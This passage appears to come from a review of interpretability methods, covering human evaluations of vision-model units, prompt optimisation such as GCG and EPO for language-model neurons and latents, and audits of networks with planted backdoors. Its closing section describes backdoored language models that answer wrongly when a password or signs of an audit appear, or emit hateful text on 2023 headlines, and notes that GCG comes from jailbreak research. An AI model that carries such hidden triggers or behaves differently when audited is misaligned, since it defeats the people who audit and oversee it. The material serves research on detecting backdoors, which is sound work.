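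In the second task, participants described the latent in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched nine small crops of the exemplars, taken where the latent responded most. The similarity scores fall in a narrow range. A description paired with images of a different latent scores about 0.19 on average, and even good matches stay below about 0.35.

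About 440 people took part, and the 377 who passed the checks gave some 13,400 usable answers. The study tested nearly 6,000 latents, most with only one or two clicks, because a pilot had shown that testing more units improves the estimate for a model more than testing each unit repeatedly. The table gives the average confidence and the median scores for both tasks, with the clicking scores multiplied by 100.

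| Model | Learned from | Clicking | Description | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on both tasks. The comparison with ViT-S is less certain, because DINOv3 and CLIP were less than one point behind it on clicking and scored above it when the researchers compared the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B scored highest with both methods.

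Interpreting the description scores requires more caution, because they compare a description with the images that the participant has just seen. For a latent that responds to grass, "cow" could score well if the crops included part of a cow. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot establish whether a description is true of the latent. They did check that the result does not depend on CLIP. With six other scoring models, ViT-B still had the highest score among the five models of its size, and SigLIP still had the lowest.

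### Accuracy, locality and confidence

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their interpretability scores and performance on standard vision tasks, and conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its capability. But they tested only six models, so only a very strong correlation could have been significant. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with the clicking scores and −0.60 with the description scores, close to the −0.5 found across 835 models in the automated study. The data fit a moderate tendency for better classifiers to be harder to interpret at least as well as no relationship.

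The best predictor of the clicking scores was locality, the degree to which a latent responds in a small part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. This makes sense, because it is easier to see what a latent responds to when the response is confined to a dog's ear than when it covers half a photograph. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, had much higher clicking scores than DINOv2. But when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared individual units within their models, they found almost no relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did in the forced-choice task. Locality may matter more for pointing than for recognising similar images, or some other difference between the six models that is correlated with locality may explain the clicking scores.

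Participants' confidence did not show which models they understood less well. They were most confident about DINOv2, yet it had the lowest clicking score of the six models and the second-lowest description score. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so participants felt about equally sure of every model, even though clicking scores differed by as much as 15 points.

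## Language models: optimised prompts against natural text

The human experiments described so far all used images. Language models take text as input, and text cannot change gradually. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can fade from green to red, but there are no small steps between the words "green" and "red". Partly for this reason, most researchers who study language models search a corpus for strongly activating passages instead of synthesising them. Workable synthesis methods now exist, and natural text has turned out to have a serious weakness too.

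### Why gradient ascent fails on text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT) that tends to be similar for words with similar meanings. Embeddings are continuous, so researchers can run gradient ascent on them, but the result is hardly ever the embedding of a real token.

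In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised one-token inputs to activate each of 924 BERT neurons. The optimised inputs gave an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron gave 1.28 on average, about 3 per cent as much. The optimised inputs were also far from any word. Their average cosine similarity to the closest one was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit" in BERT. For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most, so rounding to the closest word doesn't help.

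Baeumel and colleagues take the 3 per cent as a sign that explaining a neuron with words misses most of what it encodes, which seems too strong. Someone could give a noisy image to a classifier, but in normal use BERT never receives an embedding that belongs to no token, so most of the 42.5 comes from inputs that cannot occur in normal use. They also compared only with single words, and a whole sentence might activate the same neurons more.

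An older method keeps the search closer to real words by using, at each position, a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with positive weights that add up to one. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights while a gradually falling temperature setting pushes nearly all the weight onto a single token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. The resulting five-word sequences activated the neurons more than the best sequences from a corpus did.

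Some of the optimised sequences corrected a misleading impression from the corpus. One neuron helps the model predict the word "race". The natural sequence that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing, but the optimised sequence mentioned both horses and motorcycles. In the part of the model that predicts what a picture looks like, the most activating natural sequences contained words such as "a" and "and" because captions do. The optimised ones rarely did, so these neurons apparently ignore such words. As with the cow and the grass, the natural inputs mixed what activates a neuron with what merely accompanies it, and here synthesis did separate the two.

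The method did not transfer to BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, yet the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one failed run, the best word for the position, "hands", had lost nearly all its weight by the time the temperature fell, and the search could not recover it. In another case, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so gradient ascent had no slope to follow.

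### Ranking token swaps by gradient

Newer methods work with real tokens at every step and use the gradient only to decide which changes to try. Write the token at position $p$ as a list $e_p$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the activation $f$ has a gradient with respect to every entry,

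$$g_{p,v} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{p,v}},$$

including the entries that are 0. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at that position should then change the activation by roughly $g_{p,v} - g_{p,u}$. For a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of BERT's size, one backward run through the network gives an estimate for each of about 305,000 possible swaps.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. The method therefore samples candidates from the best-ranked swaps, runs the model on each to measure its actual activation, keeps the best and repeats. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from research on prompts that make language models ignore their safety training. Its prompts are usually gibberish, which is fine for that research but a problem for someone trying to work out what a unit detects.

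Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unlikely text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big).$$

Here $m(t_{\le i})$ is a language model's prediction of the next token from the first $i$ tokens. $H$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the actual next token. The sum is large when the text contains many tokens to which the model gave low probability, so $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search gives up for fluency, as in the penalties on images. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues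 therefore count anything below about 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

No single value of $\lambda$ suits every unit, so EPO uses several at once (eight between 0.1 and 10 in the published experiments). It keeps one prompt for each value and creates variants of every prompt by gradient-ranked swaps. For each $\lambda$, it selects the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$, whichever prompt it came from. Because the search easily gets stuck, every 30 rounds EPO discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the set from that one.

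The result is an approximation to the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. Take two prompts for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" has an activation of 3.03 and a cross-entropy of about 4.5. "UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA" has an activation of 3.54 and a cross-entropy of about 8.2. With $\lambda = 1$ the first prompt scores higher, at $-1.5$ against $-4.7$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the second scores higher, at 2.72 against 2.58. A reader who sees both can conclude that the neuron has something to do with television and that the less fluent prompt adds little.

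### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in detail by running EPO 60 times from different random prompts. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". A fairly natural prompt ending in "so for example" produced an activation of 7.3.

The search also found triggers that few people would think to look for. The neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", and to odd combinations such as "for EX'd example", which produced an activation of 8.9. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and that its activation rises when more than one is present. Ordinary text would probably not have prompted this hypothesis, because people seldom write "ie for example".

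A corpus search would rarely turn up the misspellings, because they are uncommon. Even if it did, they might not make the list of the most strongly activating passages. The prompt with "Exsample" reached only 5.0, well below many ordinary phrases, so it would rank far down. The misspellings don't overturn the label "phrases that introduce an example", but they extend it to cases that a person would probably have guessed wrong.

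The prompts also activated the neuron more than natural text did, even at a similar level of fluency. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average for real text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the 64 most strongly activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

That advantage may not be general. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for the text that activated each direction most strongly. With no limit on fluency, EPO found stronger activations than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. When only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 counted, the corpus search did slightly better. For these directions, the extra activation came from very unlikely text, though random directions may behave differently from neurons.

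The results for the "example" neuron also varied a great deal between runs. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 it ranged from 0 to 8.6. This matters because almost everything that activates the neuron above 5 has to do with examples, while many other things can produce lower activations. Someone who ran the search once and reached only 2.4 could easily have named the neuron after something unrelated, and the output would not have revealed the mistake.

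The label therefore holds for roughly the upper half of the activation range that the searches reached. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis neglects the other things the neuron responds to. They could not find a label for a neuron in layer 3, even at its highest activations. It responded to words like "modules", to numbered lists and to "depending". The optimised prompts exceeded its highest activation on natural text, 4.6, but did not make it easier to interpret.

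### From neurons to sparse autoencoder latents

If neurons respond to several things, latents are a natural unit to try next. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to latents of two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 1 2B. The optimised prompts mostly agreed with the natural examples. But optimising for one latent that had seemed to be about something being prohibited produced prompts about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first reading was probably wrong.

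This is uncertain because their search maximised how far the model's activations pointed along the latent's direction $d_i$, not the latent's output $s_i$, which the autoencoder computes with a different set of weights. The two usually rise together, but a prompt that maximises one may not maximise the other. They also noticed that some prompts contained odd fragments such as "shenan", and suspected that the search had picked these up as a side effect.

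Synthesis can also find text that would be very hard to find in a corpus, such as text that activates two latents at once. Shabalin and colleagues used EPO to find a prompt that strongly activated a latent about legalisation and another about Wonder Woman on the same token, though only by giving fluency very little weight. They spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt by hand and failed.

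Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, ran a much larger test, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose the latents to cover a wide range in how often each is active, how many different tokens activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or whole passages. Their method, also called ADAPT, is a response to the way earlier searches got stuck:

1. It builds up its starting prompts by adding tokens that the model itself considers likely, and keeps those that activate the latent most.
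2. It then improves them by two kinds of swap, one ranked by gradient as in GCG and one drawn from the model's own predictions.
3. It divides the prompts into three groups that do not compete fully with one another, so that near-copies of one early success cannot take over.
4. It increases the penalty on unlikely text only gradually, leaving the early search almost free.

Activations tend to be much larger in later layers, so Cardoso and colleagues divide each prompt's activation by that of the best natural example for the same latent. A ratio above 1 means the prompt activates the latent more strongly than any natural example in the corpus. ADAPT's average ratio was the highest or tied for the highest in all six layers. Of the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, and BEAST, a gradient-free search that adds only likely tokens, did slightly better in the last ones. ADAPT combines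 the two approaches, and its ratio varied less from layer to layer.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70 per cent of latents, than EPO for 79 per cent and than BEAST for 84 per cent. EPO also reached a lower activation than GCG more often than a higher one. These comparisons put EPO at a disadvantage because they ignore fluency, which EPO optimises along with activation. When *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) counted only reasonably fluent prompts, EPO's prompts beat GCG's for 92 per cent of latents and the best corpus examples for 95 per cent.

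Cardoso and colleagues also checked how well the gradient predicts which swaps will help. Among the candidates that GCG tried, those with better gradient ranks were hardly more likely to raise the activation, but the few very large improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. Chance also affected the results, as repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by about a fifth of the best natural activation. The wide spread for Pythia's "example" neuron was therefore probably not peculiar to that neuron.

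### Does fluency make prompts easier to interpret?

In images, unconstrained ascent produces noise, and a penalty or other constraint makes the result legible. EPO applies this idea to text. Cardoso and colleagues tested it by having three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 latents. Fifty were mostly difficult latents from later layers, and the other ten were latents for which a search had already beaten the best natural example.

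For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the researchers, the natural examples, and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty ($\lambda = 1$) and one from ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matches the examples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

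The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Higher activations went with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG's prompts. Nearly all the GCG prompts that produced higher activations than the best natural example were interpretable, whether or not they were gibberish. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than those from both versions of GCG. In a separate test, stronger fluency penalties made it harder for GCG to reach high activations.

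Text probably differs from images in this respect because the vocabulary is already a strong constraint. Most tokens, unlike single pixels, mean something on their own, so a person can see that "fangs calzone raspberries" followed by "pizzas" is mainly about food without any help from grammar. However, the result concerns only one penalty weight in one method. ADAPT itself uses a fluency penalty late in its search, and the raters never saw prompts it produced without that penalty. Fluency also gives some idea of whether the model would ever receive such a prompt, which matters for understanding how a unit behaves in practice.

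A more serious limitation is that the raters already had an explanation, so they judged whether a prompt fitted it, not whether the prompt would have led them to it. The top mark also required a close match with the natural examples, and a prompt that showed a clear but different pattern could get at most 4. The test therefore treats natural text as the standard and cannot show that a synthetic prompt corrected it, since a prompt that revealed a latent's natural examples to be misleading would have lost marks.

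### One neuron, several meanings

Natural examples can mislead because the pattern they suggest may depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were all questions about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top sentences reported events and began with a date, and in novels they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

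To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, the novels and two Wikipedia datasets. They represented each sentence by the activations at the special token that BERT adds to its start. They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences, which were either the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

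| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were not purely imagined, since random sets seldom had them. But they changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The second row of the table shows that random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear theme among a unit's top examples is no evidence that training made that unit represent anything in particular. Similarly, the latents of the partly frozen sparse autoencoders discussed earlier were nearly as easy to describe as those of fully trained ones.

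Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. The four corpora occupied largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. The sentences farthest along a given direction are therefore of a different kind in each corpus.

This explains why the patterns differ but not why there are patterns at all. They attribute the patterns to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are then likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the topic doesn't become more common along that direction. To test this, they compared how close the top sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours. The two measures were more alike for directions in which annotators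 had found a pattern than for the rest. The difference is statistically clear but does not look large, with average scores of 0.026 and 0.010 on a scale that runs to 1.

The remaining cause is differences between annotators. The number of patterns they found ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction, and for 38 per cent of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern where the other did not.

In the Quora corpus, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1 per cent of sentences that lay farthest from the others, even though these accounted for 48 per cent of all top-ten places. It also persisted when they removed the farthest 10 per cent.

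Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some directions in BERT have at least partly the same meaning across corpora. They counted how often common words appeared at five levels of a neuron's activation. For 1.9 per cent of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or steadily less common as activation rose in all four corpora, far more often than chance would produce. But reading the ten sentences that activate a direction most is a poor way to find out which directions are consistent.

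One remedy is to pool the corpora and rank all the sentences together. This would settle which sentences activate the neuron most, but it could hide the differences between corpora. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the others, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any of the ten from the other. A pooled top ten would therefore often come from a single corpus, and the reader would see one pattern and miss the rest.

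Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, are more optimistic. They study neurons whose output pushes the model towards one particular next token, such as "only", and argue that such neurons are more likely than others to behave consistently. They also take their examples from the Pile, which combines books, code, academic writing and other sources, and every set of top prompts they analysed came from at least two of these sources. A pattern found across several kinds of text is better evidence than one found only in Quora questions. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

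It is unclear how far the result applies to current practice. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model and recorded one activation per sentence, whereas researchers now usually examine latents token by token. The annotation covered only five to eight sets of neuron sentences per corpus. Even so, comparing corpora takes little effort, and a label that holds across several corpora is more credible than one checked on a single corpus.

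### How text differs from images

With images, people predicted a unit's responses better from photographs than from synthetic images, but there is no equivalent result for text. Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues compared activations, examples and ratings, but did not ask people to predict which of two new passages would activate a unit more. The claim that optimised prompts improve on natural text is therefore based mostly on their higher activations and on individual cases such as "exmaple" and the "race" neuron.

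Synthetic inputs may still compare better with natural ones in text than in images. A synthetic image can be unlike anything a person has seen, whereas an optimised prompt consists of the same tokens as any other text, and readers can pick out the relevant ones even when the prompt makes no sense. Natural text may also be a less reliable guide than photographs, at least because text corpora can have so little in common, as with a corpus of questions and a corpus of novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues do not examine whether different collections of photographs produce the same illusion.

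Optimised prompts depend on the starting point rather than on a corpus. Sixty runs on one neuron produced very different results, much as neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of four corpora, so a single optimised prompt is no more reliable than a single corpus. At least several runs are needed, preferably starting from different kinds of text.

Optimised prompts are most useful for rare triggers, for combinations that don't appear in natural text, and for specific questions about single units. Corpus search is better for surveying thousands of units, as it is with images, because one pass over the corpus covers them all. Shabalin and colleagues recommend EPO for studying individual latents during development but call it inefficient for many at once. The two methods also work well together, since a search of several corpora can give every unit a provisional label and optimised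 prompts can then test the few labels that matter most.

As with images, searching a corpus can also find text that activates a unit only moderately. This matters for the "example" neuron, which is easy to label only when its activation is above 5.

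## Tests with planted backdoors and spurious cues

Someone who can tell which of two photographs activates a unit more has learned something about the unit, but an auditor wants to find faults. Researchers can test whether a method helps with this by deliberately training a fault into a network and checking whether the method reveals it. Because they know the fault is there, they can tell if the method misses it. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network, so nobody can say what an inspection of it has missed.

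Such a test can ask three questions:

1. Is the network abnormal?
2. Which inputs set off the fault?
3. Can a person name the trigger?

A method can succeed on one of these and fail on the others. For example, the synthetic images from a tampered road-sign classifier might look slightly odd, which would suggest that something is wrong without revealing the yellow sticker that triggers the backdoor.

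### Abnormal and normal networks compared

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) studied the first two questions. They compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones. The normal networks differed from one another only in the random seed used in training.

Ten of the abnormal networks were trained in unusual ways that usually made them noticeably less accurate. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had backdoors, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point but made them almost always wrong when the trigger was present. Four were trained on data in which 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the images had a spurious cue, the number of the correct class, printed in the bottom right corner. Three were trained without images of one class, such as backpacks. The last was trained on photographs with blurred faces, which made it worse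 at recognising harmonicas, for instance.

One of the methods they tested was the caricature, a synthetic image that exaggerates what a layer responds to in a given photograph. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for the photograph $x$. The caricature is

$$\mathrm{Caricature}_\ell(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x).$$

This is activation maximisation for a direction, using the layer's response to the photograph as the weights. If a layer responds to a picture of a dog mainly with units for fur and ears, images with more fur and more ears score higher. In practice, the method needs the same kinds of constraint as other feature visualisations.

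To decide whether a network was abnormal, Denain and Steinhardt compared its caricatures with those of the normal networks. Let $z$ be the suspect network's caricature of a photograph, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the caricatures that the $n = 12$ normal networks produce for the same photograph. The anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z, z_i)}{\dfrac{2}{n(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

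Here $d$ is LPIPS, an automatic measure that compares the activations two images produce in another network to estimate how different they look. A score of 1 means that the suspect's caricature differs from the normal ones as much as they differ from one another. If those average distances are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1.2.

They averaged the scores over 50 photographs and seven layers, and flagged a network if its average was higher than that of every normal network. This rule is fairly lenient, because a thirteenth normal network, scored the same way, would have about a 1 in 13 chance of being flagged.

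For the second question, they used 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the network behaved abnormally, such as photographs with the trigger added. The localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect method scores 1, and scores between 0.4 and 0.6 are indistinguishable from chance. The table gives the range of scores across the seven layers and all the networks of each kind.

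| Kind of network | Number | Flagged by caricatures | Localisation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | Not tested |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 6 | 6 | Not tested |
| Trained on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | Not tested |
| Backdoored | 6 | 6 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Trained with a spurious cue | 4 | 1 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Trained with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0.28 to 0.82 |
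| Trained without one class | 3 | 0 | 0.32 to 0.67 |

The perfect result for backdoors depended on combining layers and on the choice of image distance. No single layer flagged more than five of the six networks, and the combined score also flagged only five when a different version of the image distance was used.

The 50 photographs did not contain the triggers, so the caricatures probably reflected side effects of the tampered training rather than the backdoor being triggered. Those side effects may have been large, because in half of the backdoored networks the trigger appeared in 30 to 50 per cent of the training images, far more than an attacker needs.

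The deepest layer distinguished images with the trigger from ordinary ones fairly well, with scores of 0.69 to 0.93 for the six backdoored networks. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has only photographs without it, and on those, that layer alone flagged none of the six networks as abnormal.

Caricatures did not reveal the problem in any of the three networks trained without one of the classes. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out a class hardly changes what a network's layers detect, because classes share most of their features. If so, the caricatures may have been accurate, and the fault was in how the networks used those features. Pictures of what units detect would not reveal such a fault, however good they were.

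The study also tested four kinds of heatmap, which were better at localisation, scoring 0.94 or more for every backdoored network. One of them, integrated gradients, flagged all four networks with the spurious cue but only one of the six with backdoors, almost the reverse of the caricatures' result. None of the five methods flagged the networks with blurred faces or a missing class.

All these results come from LPIPS, an automatic measure of image distance. Denain and Steinhardt looked at some of the pictures and found them consistent with the scores, but did not test whether other people would notice the differences. A person might miss a difference that LPIPS detects, or notice a small but telling detail that LPIPS gives little weight.

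The test also required 12 networks known to be normal. Someone who has bought a single network may have nothing to compare it with. Even if other networks are available, they usually differ in design and training settings as well as random seed, and this ordinary variation could hide a subtle fault. Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose, so a method's failure on them is stronger evidence than its success.

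### Asking people to name the trigger

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could identify a backdoor's trigger from synthetic images. The researchers planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in one ResNet-50, with four of each of three types.

| Type of trigger | What sets off the backdoor | Example | How often it works |
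|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A change to the look of the whole image | A jaguar-skin style makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each patch or style, the researchers tampered with only one training image in 3,000. Half of these backdoors worked only on images of a particular class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan.

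They compared nine tools. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which synthesised images either for the output unit of the wrong class or for ten units in the layer before it. For each choice, one version used Fourier coordinates and the other used a small network to draw the image. TABOR was a method built specifically to reconstruct triggers. The remaining four started from adversarial patches, which are small pictures that change a classifier's answer when someone pastes them into a photograph. One can write the search for such a patch $p$ as

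$$p^* = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\log P_c(x \oplus \tau(p))\big] - \lambda R(p),$$

where $x$ is a random photograph, $x \oplus \tau(p)$ is that photograph with the patch pasted in after a random change of position and appearance, $P_c$ is the probability of the wrong class and $R$ is a penalty such as total variation. Ordinary feature visualisation looks for an image that strongly suggests "cicada". This search looks for something that turns pictures of other things into cicadas, which is much closer to the definition of a trigger.

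The simplest of the four tools optimised the pixels of the patch. Two others used an image generator to produce it. The fourth, SNAFUE, searched a collection of natural images for patches that the network processed much like the synthetic ones.

Each tool supplied ten images for each backdoor, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

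On average, no single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best were SNAFUE, the two tools with image generators, and feature visualisation of the output unit with a drawing network. TABOR and both Fourier versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success. One of the Fourier versions visualised the same output unit as the drawing network version, so the way a picture is produced can determine whether it reveals a fault. Combining the tools gave the highest score, though not by a significant margin, and no tool worked reliably for style triggers.

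Images of the ten inner units helped less than images of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through many units together, and that a reader who looks at units separately sees many irrelevant features. This would be a problem for manual auditing, which examines one unit at a time.

However, the way they selected the inner units may also explain the result. They ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled one unit's activation at a time and kept the ten units that most raised the wrong class's score. A unit that responds only to a trigger has zero activation on photographs without that trigger, so doubling its activation has no effect. The procedure would therefore miss the unit that an auditor most needs to see. Inspecting every unit would avoid this problem, but the auditor would have far more images to look at.

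The participants also had help that a real auditor would lack. The tools were given the wrong class that each backdoor produced. Without that information, an auditor would have to examine ten images for each of 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images per tool. The participants chose from a list of options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues warn that forced choices can make a useless image look successful, because even noise may resemble one option more than the others. They suspect this happened with some of TABOR's images.

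A separate test measured whether heatmaps help an auditor who already has an image containing the trigger patch. Most of the 16 heatmap methods were little or no better at marking the trigger than a simple edge detector. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, consistently did better. These results are compatible with the high localisation scores in Denain and Steinhardt's study, where a heatmap only had to look different from those of normal networks and did not have to show where the trigger was.

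### The follow-up competition

The best single tool scored 49 per cent, and a competition invited other researchers to beat that score. Entrants could also try to name four secret natural-feature triggers by any method, with no list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the ranking and the number of secret triggers each team named.

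| Entry | Approach | Uses a clean network for comparison | Rank in the survey | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to draw patches | Yes | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Synthesises a patch, has one model describe it and another redraw it | No | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Lists concepts, in words, that affect the class score | Yes | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Synthesises images for the output unit | No | 4 | 3 of 4 |
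| SNAFUE | Searches for natural patches | No | Not entered | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record in the survey. The secret triggers are arguably the better test, since the teams had to produce the answers themselves. They named a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, although these backdoors worked on only 18 to 40 per cent of images. But the people interpreting the output had developed the tools and knew there were exactly four triggers. The two teams that named all four also compared the network with a clean one, an advantage Denain and Steinhardt also had.

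Of these entries, Prototype Generation is the closest to ordinary activation maximisation. Maximising the class score tended to bring out the strong, ordinary features of the class and obscure subtler ones such as triggers. Changing the objective and rewarding variety did not eliminate the problem. This is to be expected, since an image can score highly as a cicada without containing the trigger, a fork. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 discourage any resemblance to the target class, which makes the trigger more likely to appear.

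FEUD's success varied widely between triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, gives its score for each one. People recognised the clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time and the sandwich 88 per cent, but the apple only 3 per cent and two of the styles 5 per cent. Scores that far below chance mean that the pictures led people to wrong answers. FEUD's description of the elephant-skin style was a plate of food with a banana, which is coherent but has no useful relation to the trigger. When a model redraws unclear patterns as familiar objects, people can mistake a failed search for a successful one.

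### Backdoors in language models

Searches for triggers in text have done much worse. The 2026 version of ContextBench, by Graham and colleagues, includes language models with planted backdoors. Some models answer science questions wrongly when a password appears. Another does so when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing it, and another produces a hateful sentence in response to news headlines from 2023. The researchers used GCG and EPO, the prompt-optimisation methods described earlier, to search for text that makes the planted behaviour more likely, then checked 50 of each method's prompts for the trigger.

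| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Password of one token | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Password of two or three tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In a further group of models, where the trigger is a password that switches off refusals, EPO again found only single-token passwords.

Graham and colleagues explain that the search fails on longer passwords because finding part of the password earns no reward. If the password is "lovely blooming flower", a prompt that contains only "flower" may produce no more wrong answers than a prompt with none of the words. A method that improves a prompt one token at a time then gets no signal to keep "flower" while it searches for the other words.

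The headlines gave slightly better results, probably because many different headlines set off the behaviour and sometimes a single word was enough. For instance, EPO's prompts mentioned Ukraine and the Russian politician Navalny, so a reader might guess that recent news was involved.

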